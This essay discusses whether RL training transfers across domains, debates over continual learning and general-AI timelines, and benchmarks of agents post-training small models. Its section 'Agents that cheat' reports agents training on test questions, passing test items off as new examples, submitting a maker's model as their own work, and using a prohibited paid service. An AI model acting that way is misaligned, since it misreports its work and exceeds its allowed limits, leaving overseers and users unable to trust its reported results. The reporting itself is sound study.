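The comparison is not quite even, because Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model with more room to improve. Results can differ even for a single model. Huan and colleagues found that mathematics training slightly improved Qwen's instruction following, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.6.

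They explain the mixed results by dividing the model's work into two stages. The model first chooses a strategy, such as using algebra or checking every case, and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that earned rewards more likely and the others less likely, and these preferences carry over to new problems that the model represents in a similar way. Performance on a new task improves if the favoured strategies work on it, but gets worse if the task needs a strategy that training has suppressed, even though the model may still be able to carry that strategy out.

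The same training can help one model and harm another. Suppose training rewards algebra and checking every case, and a new task can be solved by algebra or by estimating. In the simplest version of the theory, training removes the unrewarded strategies and leaves the rest in the same proportions to each other as before.

| Strategy | Works on the new task? | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
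|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Yes | 40% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Checking every case | No | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Estimating | Yes | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guessing | No | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance of a strategy that works | | 50% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

Model A used to guess most of the time, and now uses algebra. Model B was good at the task because it estimated, and training has removed that habit. Real training replaces habits less completely, but whether a model got better or worse at the task would still depend on the habits it started with.

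To look for such shifts, the researchers had a language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 problems by strategy, using 16 attempts at each problem before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the attempts after training used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier attempts at the same problem. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether the model learned these strategies during training or already used them rarely and training made them more common. The researchers did not examine Gemma's strategies, so the explanation for why the two models diverged is still untested.

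Giving a model many more attempts is another way to look for lost or hidden abilities. With 1,024 attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems, the untrained Qwen solved 90% at least once and the trained one solved 83%, a difference of only two problems. On BoxNet, a puzzle Qwen rarely solved, training raised the share solved at least once from 34% to 51%.

Developers cannot tell from a list of training tasks what a model will be able to do elsewhere, so someone has to test each new model in each domain that matters. Even if transfer were free, part of *c* would remain, because this checking is one of its six parts.

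### How far small models are a guide

The largest model in these studies has 32 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. The leading companies' models are thought to be much larger, and they train on many kinds of task together. Both differences could change the result. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests with robot arms, for instance, pooling the data clearly harmed only the smaller model. Hu and colleagues found no such benefit from size, but they compared only a few pairs of large and small models.

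Most of the heavy losses also followed practice in a single domain, and no company would train a general model on one domain alone. The studies are good evidence that transfer is not automatic and that it depends on the base model as well as the tasks, but weak evidence of how much a frontier model learns about one office from practising in another. A direct test would compare the same large model before and after training on a known set of environments, but companies rarely release both versions or a list of the environments they used.

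### Mechanize's prediction

In June 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that weak transfer was a temporary result of too little variety in training environments. They compared RL with language models before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a model separately for each task. They expected RL across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new work, as training on varied text had done with GPT-3.

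They estimated that this would take about 10,000 years of tasks, measured by how long a person would need to do them. They scaled up from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take a person about six years of nonstop work. RL on the scale of the largest companies' pretraining would use about a thousand times as much computing power. At the same ratio of tasks to computing power, that comes to 6,000 years, which they rounded up because the ratio may change.

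Building that many tasks by hand would be hard. Ten thousand years without a break is about 88 million hours. If each task took a person eight hours to complete and cost $1,000 to build, the developer would need 11 million tasks and $11 billion, before paying for computing. Barnett and colleagues therefore proposed *replication training*, in which a model rebuilds an existing piece of software from a detailed description. The copy should behave exactly like the original, so the original serves as the answer key. Engineers still have to write thorough tests, but they do not have to invent the task.

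Mechanize sells RL environments, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs building them. The company would gain from persuading AI developers that they need vastly more environments. The argument does have a precedent in DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, although that agent could learn quickly only inside its own simulator.

Since then, the market has moved in the direction Mechanize predicted. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, more than 35 companies had begun selling environments, in subjects including chip design, tax and medical records. The known quantities are still far below 10,000 years. If each of DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks took a person eight hours, the total would be about 23 years. The leading American companies may have used much more, but they do not publish totals.

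RL has also come with broad improvements. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so the gains across these models over 18 months came from later training, mainly RL. GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts on about 71% of the tasks in GDPval, a test that covers 44 occupations. This suggests that RL teaches more than the exact tasks it covers. But OpenAI was buying training tasks in many professions at the time, so some of the test may have resembled what the model had practised.

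GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is the result closest to what Mechanize predicted. Practice on similar games may explain part of that score, and outsiders do not know how much of the improvement came from RL rather than a better base model. The prediction still looks more plausible than it did in June 2025, but only for tasks with clear goals. The scheduling test is closer to ordinary office work and gives less reason for confidence, because agents often failed to work out which calendar to use.

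Barnett and colleagues did not expect replication training to automate all work. They thought it could produce systems that complete large software projects from a precise description, but doubted that those systems would be competent managers. Most workplaces also lack precise descriptions of their work. Before a model can practise one company's way of reporting revenue, somebody at the company has to notice that it differs from other companies' methods and explain how.

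## Does paying to train each skill show that general AI is far off?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that general AI was not close because AI companies were buying training environments one skill at a time. In his view, they would have little reason to do this if models could learn at work as people do. A new employee, for example, usually picks up a company's way of reporting revenue in a few weeks by making mistakes and asking colleagues.

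### Patel's dilemma

The argument has four steps.

1. AI companies pay to train models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
2. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they won't.
3. If they will, training them in each skill beforehand is pointless.
4. If they won't, general AI isn't imminent, because people do their jobs largely by learning on them.

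Patel thought the companies' spending showed that they expected models to keep learning poorly on the job. He sets a high standard for general AI, which would have to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. He thinks models lack continual learning. Patel (2025) had argued in June that large companies weren't transforming their work with language models because the models lacked basic abilities of this kind, not because managers were too resistant to change.

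Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model to do it. Patel agreed, but thought it would not be worth the effort to train one for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. So far, as with the bakery, this is a claim about whether AI will be used. Patel turns it into a claim about capability by pointing out that a person can learn the task without such a project, because a colleague can explain the difference and correct a few mistakes.

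Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, was struck by how much AI companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions, answers and reasoning for models to learn from. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) called this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". He took it as a sign that models lack the core of learning that general AI must have, though he changed his forecast only slightly because of it.

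The comparison with expert systems fits the experts' work better than it fits the results. SACON's rules were useful only for structural analysis, while training a language model in one subject sometimes improves it in others. Expert systems stayed narrow because each payment to an expert bought one skill, so the comparison holds only to the extent that this is still true of language models.

The second step of the dilemma is also too simple, because a model might learn a little on the job. Patel himself expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as few-shot learning did after GPT-3, and in December 2025 he thought it might take another five to ten years to reach human level. A model halfway to that level would still benefit from earlier training, as a junior doctor benefits from medical school. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to the June essay, Mowshowitz noted that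 for years many employees cost their employers more than they bring in. People also do a great deal of rehearsing, though they don't have to rehearse every program they will ever use.

### A skill that every copy can use

Models also have an advantage over people because every copy of a model has the skills the original learned. On the earlier estimate, training a model in one office application costs $700,000, or 70 cents per customer if a million customers use the result. It would be wasteful for a million copies to learn the same menus separately, even if they could. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he argues that people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on knowledge specific to one company, where a single customer would bear the whole cost. Neither side has measured how much of most jobs depends on such knowledge.

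Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the third step in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said Anthropic builds RL environments to give the model enough variety to generalise to tasks it has never practised, not to cover every skill. Like Mechanize, he compares this to the effect of varied text on language models. GPT-1, which learned mostly from literary text, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. If RL works the same way, training in separate skills isn't pointless even when models are about to learn on the job, because it teaches them to do so. The transfer studies support this only in part, and mostly with small models.

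A company that expects its models to soon pick up new skills on their own may still pay to train those skills now, to win customers in the meantime. If a skill costs $700,000 to train and brings in $2 million a year, it pays for itself in about four months, so it is worth buying even if the company expects the skill to be free in two years. This weakens Patel's inference from the companies' spending. He observed that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, and concluded that a company that teaches this must doubt its models will soon learn such skills on their own.

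He also doubted that more RL would keep producing large gains, and cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a gain as large as one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL computing. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains the reasoning behind a related figure. On a mathematics competition, OpenAI's o1 model improved from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computing to answer each question. With 100 times as much RL training, it improved only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the first gain would therefore take 100 × 100, or 10,000 times as much training. Epoch AI objects that Ord read these slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on one axis, and that another training method had more than twice the slope of a common one in smaller experiments. The estimate also concerns progress within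 mathematics, so it is weak evidence about how many domains a given amount of training can cover.

Copies of a model may also be able to pool what they learn at work. One reader replied to Patel that a group of models could learn a job faster than a person even if each model learned very inefficiently. For example, if a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person who learns a job in six months, 10,000 copies working at once would gain that experience in about 18 days. The reader imagined the group running the whole process, including noticing which skills customers needed, building environments and training on them.

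Pooling what copies of a model learn works when thousands of them do the same job. It wouldn't help the biologist much, because her laboratory has a limited number of slides and other laboratories prepare theirs differently. Customers may also refuse to let a model carry what it learned at their company to a competitor. Patel agrees that pooling would be very powerful, and once expected it to be the main source of progress after general AI arrives, but he thinks the returns will shrink. After the first thousand AI consultants had learned a great deal, the millionth would rarely come across anything new.

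### Can notes do the work of learning?

Another reply is that models can already learn on the job by reading. Amodei compares learning from a long input to human on-the-job learning, though he considers it weaker and shorter-lived. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. His strongest example is programming, where a model can read a company's code and immediately know what a new engineer might need six months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what an employee needs to know is already in the code. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, which nobody has written down.

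In his June essay, Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one. No pupil would learn to play that way. Mowshowitz answered that a model differs from a human pupil because it can take in hundreds of thousands of words of notes, write programs to help itself, and restart from exactly the same state as often as the teacher likes.

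An editor who works 900 hours in six months and spends a third of them in conversation, at 150 words a minute, hears or says about 2.7 million words, or 3.6 million tokens. That is too much for a million-token input, even before counting any video, so some of it has to be left out. Patel complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested recording the reason in a code comment. That works when someone knows in advance what will matter, but the builders of expert systems found that people often can't say what they know until a case comes up that requires it.

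The best evidence that keeping notes works is GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, where it kept notes on each new game. But in a game, the player quickly learns whether a move worked. A video editor may wait weeks to find out that a cut lost viewers, and may never be sure that the cut was the cause.

Notes do have one advantage over changes to the weights. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* asks what use on-the-job learning would be if the model "resets every two months", when the company releases a new one. A replacement can read its predecessor's notes on the first day, but it would have to relearn anything stored only in the old weights, which adds to the cost of upkeep.

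Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether anything is missing. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. Models are worse at judging their own work, and they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. If he is right, a model that needs 1,000 examples where a person needs five has a high adaptation cost that may keep falling without a new discovery, and Patel's two possibilities differ only in degree.

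### Automating AI research first

One reply is that companies don't need models that learn like people, only models good enough at AI research to find out how to build ones that do. Patel found this reply the least convincing in 2025, and compared the plan to the old joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. He questioned how a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that researchers had worked on for most of a century.

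Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had already given an answer in his response to the June essay. He argued that automated researchers would only have to speed up the ordinary process of trying ideas, without needing a flash of insight, for an advance that might otherwise come in 2032 to come several years sooner. Fitting ten years of progress into two would require research to run at five times its normal speed on average.

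An outside estimate of the current speed appeared in November 2026, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. They calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. If that multiplier stayed the same, ten years of progress would still take almost six years. Their much shorter forecast depends on faster research producing better AI researchers, which then speed up research again.

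Patel changed his mind the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. Within about two years, models went from struggling with high-school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. They did it by combining ideas from different fields and trying far more possibilities than a person would. Patel thinks this approach suits AI research even better than mathematics, because an AI company is satisfied with a training method that works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

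In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he keeps his diagnosis, calling GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But he has given up the fourth step of the dilemma. Models that can't learn on the job may still be good enough at AI research to produce successors that can, so their weakness no longer shows that general AI is far away.

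This depends on whether researchers can measure progress towards general AI, since an automated researcher needs a score to optimise. Patel proposes several, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game and whether a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that choosing a score that can't be gamed is most of the work of building general AI. The ARC-AGI-3 results lend her objection some support. GPT-6 Astra learned the benchmark's simple games quickly but still can't do the editor's job, so a model can do very well on a sensible measure without gaining the ability it was meant to track.

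In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions whether better AI research leads to better AI in other fields. Sceptics have long argued that progress in those fields depends on collecting data from them. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings shouldn't change the sceptics' minds about this. Speeding up research at Anthropic wouldn't give it more macrophage slides. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this would make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

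Patel replies that AI researchers can improve data without being experts in anything else. A study he funded compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text, both of which AI researchers can do. But this is evidence about pretraining, which uses text that already exists, while Millidge's experts were supplying data that could not be obtained by filtering the web.

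Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* takes a middle position, that data shortages will slow progress but won't stop AI from automating most economic work soon afterwards. A better learning method might need less data from each domain, in which case the speed of research would matter in every domain. Patel and Tadepalli really disagree on this point, and METR's visit to Anthropic couldn't settle it.

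### Newcomers and revenue

If models are already so capable, it is odd that they do so little of the world's work. The usual explanation is that companies take years to adopt any new technology. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that general AI could do whatever they do. Patel quotes this and adds that AI should be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and an employer happy with one copy could get another just like it, without the risk of a bad hire.

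The comparison slightly overstates how easily immigrants start new jobs. Foreign doctors often have to requalify, and new arrivals benefit from payroll departments, contracts and training that employers set up for people long ago. Amodei says even Claude Code, which a programmer can start using at once, reaches large companies many months later than small ones, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to explain it to thousands of developers. He still expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology. Delays like these can explain why adoption lags by months or a few years, but not a permanent lag.

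Patel took AI companies' revenue as evidence that the models were the problem. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue at about a 10,000th of that. His estimate was too low. Anthropic alone had reached an annual rate of $9 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025, after growing about tenfold in each of the two previous years. That is about a 5,000th of total wages, which Patel put at more than $50 trillion in the Amodei interview.

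Even the corrected gap doesn't reveal how much work AI does, because AI is usually much cheaper than a person.

*revenue = total wages × share of work done × price of AI as a share of the wage*

If AI did 0.1% of the world's $50 trillion of paid work at the same price as people, it would earn $50 billion. It would earn the same amount if it did 10% of the work at a hundredth of the price. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so revenue could stay flat while AI took over far more work. Patel is right that AI capable of replacing knowledge workers would be worth trillions to its users, but competition might prevent the companies that make it from charging that much.

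The sources of AI revenue may be more informative than the total. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code was already earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Programming is easy to grade and unusually well documented, so Patel's argument would predict early success there.

### Time horizons and forecasts

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, they would take about 18 months to reach 900 hours, the half-year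 of work that Patel's editor might need to become good at the job.

That wouldn't mean that a model could replace the editor. A 27-hour task is one that a skilled tester who is new to it can finish in 27 hours, whereas the editor is valuable for knowing things by the sixth month that nobody could have put in the instructions. In METR's own results, models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at such tasks too, but from a lower level.

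The trend is more reliable than any single figure on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the true value of the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. We therefore can't assume that going from 27 hours to 270 will resemble the earlier steps.

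Forecasters who have seen the same evidence still disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the AI Futures Project has moved in the right direction but a little too far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes the views of Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, which sells training environments.

| Who | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
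| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually everything by the end of that year |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat less than a 50% chance of AI that can replace AI researchers in 2027 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation around 2040 |

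These forecasts change quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people pushed back their forecasts for general AI during 2025 because RL on mathematics and code had not carried over to messier work as they had hoped. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. He changed his forecast mainly because of METR's estimate for one company, which had a wide range. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had also conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. The forecasts are a useful record of what informed people believe, but they are weak evidence about whether the inability to learn on the job is what holds back general AI.

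### What would separate the two views

Longer time horizons, rising revenue and heavy spending on environments are consistent with both views. Patel would expect rapid progress wherever companies can build a grader, and Amodei would expect the same progress as the first stage of something broader. Even the arrival of excellent AI researchers wouldn't show which of them is right, because Patel now expects that too.

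The amount of training each *new* skill needs would be much better evidence. If Amodei is right, a model trained in 1,000 environments should need far less training in the next one than a model trained in 100. AI companies could publish this figure, since they know how many tasks they bought and how well each model did before training on them. If the figure stayed the same as the number of environments grew, Millidge's comparison with expert systems would look much stronger.

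A system built for continual learning would be another test. Patel predicted in December 2025 that some company would release one, at least in name, during 2026, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their goal as a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Sutton thinks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning erases old skills, can be cured entirely. These are still goals, and a convincing result would be an agent that learned a new job every month and could still do the first one at the end of the year.

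In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do his small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 it would learn on the job as well as a person. Amodei guessed, at about even odds, that one to three years after February 2026 an AI with six months' experience would be as good as a human editor with the same experience. Patel could test this by giving a model and a newly hired editor the same videos and comments for six months, then comparing how much each had improved since the first week. He could also give the final month's videos to a fresh copy of the model without the notes, to find out how much of the model's improvement came from experience.

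## AI agents that do the adapting

A model that can't learn a job by doing it may still be able to train another model to do it. If so, a firm could have an AI agent build a separate system for each task as the need arose, and would need neither general AI nor a team of engineers. Eric Drexler described a world of such systems in 2019, and in 2026 researchers began measuring how well agents can build them.

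### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler called his proposal Comprehensive AI Services. He used "service" to mean a task that a system performs for somebody, such as translating a document.

1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. Research and development consists of tasks, and AI can automate tasks.
3. As AI takes over more of these tasks, it speeds up the building of better AI, including better tools for building AI.
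4. Eventually these tools can produce a service for any task that people ask for.

No single service in this picture has to do every job. A request for a contract checker produces a contract checker, which may be useless at anything else. The process that builds the services is general. Drexler (2019) wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that "Automated service development is general intelligence". He explained in an EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), that he avoided the term AGI because people who use it usually mean a single agent. In his picture, agents are among the products of the development process.

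Voss wanted to solve problems once, rather than separately for each domain. Drexler accepted that each domain would need its own work, but expected AI to do most of it. In the earlier formula, *F* is the cost of the development tools and *c* is the cost of each new service.

Keeping development separate from use has some advantages. A finished translation system does not need to contain the tools used to build it. Because it stays the same while people use it, its builders can test it thoroughly before release. They can also pool the experience of many copies, as when a carmaker trains one driving system on millions of miles a day from all its cars. Drexler's services would leave most of the learning to their developer, unlike Patel's ideal worker, who learns on the job.

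Drexler's list of tasks for AI covers most parts of adaptation cost, including interpreting requests, asking for clarification, building and testing systems, monitoring them in use and upgrading them. But he thought that developing an application would still need a lot of human guidance, because somebody has to say what it should do, while basic research might need little. He also expected that defining new tasks for AI would depend on human insight "for some time to come".

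### Speed of adaptation as the goal

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI research should replace generality as its goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything they do, and learn useful tasks that they can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new skill, because no one could test every possible skill.

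Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case for specialisation with limited resources. A system that devotes all its capacity to one task should do better at it than a system that divides the same capacity among many. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer when the tasks require conflicting changes to the model's weights. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a design and training data chosen for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry would match a specialist at either task.

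They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. This is weaker support than it sounds, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn, while the jobs people do have much in common, such as language, arithmetic and solid objects. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. GPT-4 beat Bloomberg's specialised model on most of the finance tests used on both, and pooling data from many robot arms badly hurt a small model but not a very large one. Specialisation therefore looks most attractive for small models, which are also the cheapest to run.

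Some large models send each input to only part of their weights. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation inside a model that only seems general, which may be a fair description of the engineering. But a customer still gets one system that handles many domains without further work, so it saves them as much on adaptation as a truly general model would.

One objection is that a system that can quickly learn anything people do is already general, and it would meet the definition of general AI used here. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very close to Chollet's, but they object to the word "general". They argue that people seem general only because they can't perceive what they are bad at. Even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, plays poorly compared with a computer.

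Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but few people who want general AI want it to solve every possible problem. Much of the dispute is about what "general" means, and the practical disagreement is over whether to build one system for all jobs or a separate system for each.

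Measuring speed also can't replace measuring the resources used. AlphaZero learned chess far faster than any person, but only by playing millions of games on thousands of processors. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency under realistic resource limits, but their stated metric is speed alone. A firm choosing a system would want to know how many examples, how much computing and how many hours of its experts' time the adaptation took.

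### Ten hours with a small model

Both proposals need a cheap way to produce a good specialist. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this with language models. After pretraining, a model can continue a text but often fails to follow instructions, so developers train it further to make it useful. This stage is called *post-training*.

In the benchmark, an agent has ten hours to improve a small pretrained model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on a given test. It gets internet access, one H100 (an Nvidia graphics processor for AI) and a program that scores the model, but no training data or starter code. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The benchmark pairs each of four models with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations.

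In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at writing short Python functions. Before the training, the model got none of the first 20 problems right. The agent looked for a public collection of coding exercises, wrote a training program and filtered out exercises that matched the test. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours, at 38% complete. The agent cut the number of examples to 20,000, dealt with a missing file, and the model scored 28.7%. The agent then trained again on 30,000 examples and finished with a score of 37.3%.

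This took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent. Renting the processor would have cost another $23 to $28 at typical prices, for a total of about $30. At that price, the ten million workplace versions in the earlier example would cost $300 million instead of $340 billion. But few workplaces could use a model that still failed nearly two-thirds of the exercises.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March 2026 paper. The table compares the models this agent trained with the same models before training and with the versions their makers tuned.

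| Test | Untrained, no examples | Untrained, examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Makers' tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Writing Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
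| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Much of the improvement over the first column came from teaching the models to follow instructions and format answers correctly. A few solved examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the average to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 beat that by about five points, and function calling accounts for the whole difference. On the other six tests taken together, prompting did slightly better than ten hours of training. Training still saves users from having to supply the examples every time.

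*Function calling* means writing a correctly formatted command for another program, such as a request to a weather service for a particular city and date. On this task, an agent could train a small model to score higher than the version tuned by the model's own developer. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's tuned version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version.

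Google had tuned Gemma for conversation, reasoning, code and many other uses, while the agent optimised for one score. Rank and colleagues note that this made the agent's version less general. Goldfeder and colleagues would predict that result for a small model, and such a cheap specialist would fit Drexler's idea of a service. But function calling is an unusually favourable case, because the commands have exact answers and people have already published training data for it.

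### Agents that cheat

GPT-5.1 Codex Max also broke the rules on the function-calling test. Rank and colleagues found that in the ten-hour runs it had trained three of the four models on the test questions, often because it did not detect that a public file labelled "train" contained them. A language model checked every run for cheating, and a flagged run received only the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed. But the checker can make mistakes, which Rank and colleagues list among the study's limitations.

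Some of the cheating was more deliberate. Some agents copied test questions into their training data and described them as new examples. One gave up on training and submitted the model maker's own tuned version. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used a paid AI service to write training data, hours after noting that the instructions prohibited it. An audit of further runs flagged contaminated training data 23 times across five agents. Opus 4.6 had the best average score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs.

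This kind of cheating makes checking more expensive. If an agent tells a hospital that its new model is 95% accurate, the hospital has to find out how the agent got that figure. Ideally, it also needs test cases that the agent has never had access to, which somebody has to prepare and keep separate.

### Training agents to train models

Developers can train AI agents to adapt models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build practice environments for this task from published research. The agents screened papers from seven leading conferences and tasks from an evaluation platform, and found 547 candidates. For each one, they located the data, installed the software and checked that the scoring program ran.

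The team then removed tasks with unstable scores and tasks on which a weak model and a stronger one scored less than 10 points apart, which left 281. A developer would pay $281,000 for the same number of hand-built tasks at $1,000 each, which is near the middle of the usual price range. But the automatic method only works where researchers have already published the data and decided how to score the answers, so it can't produce an environment for one company's expense reports.

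Gao and colleagues next recorded stronger models attempting these tasks. Even those models repeated some mistakes. They ran several rounds of LoRA training on tiny datasets without correcting the marker for the end of an answer, so the trained model could not end its answers properly. They tried one training recipe after another without looking at what the model was getting wrong, and sometimes submitted the result in the wrong format. The team gave the models extra guidance on these points, discarded the bad recordings and trained two smaller models on the remaining 324.

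The results below come from version 1.1 of PostTrainBench and from a shorter version with 12 combinations and a five-hour limit. On the shorter version, a score of 0 means no better than the untrained model, and 100 means at least as good as the maker's tuned model.

| Agent | PostTrainBench 1.1 | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08 | 5.80 |
| The same model after practice | 29.95 | 53.29 |
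| GPT-5.5 | 27.80 | 52.96 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.52 | 56.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.36 | 62.92 |

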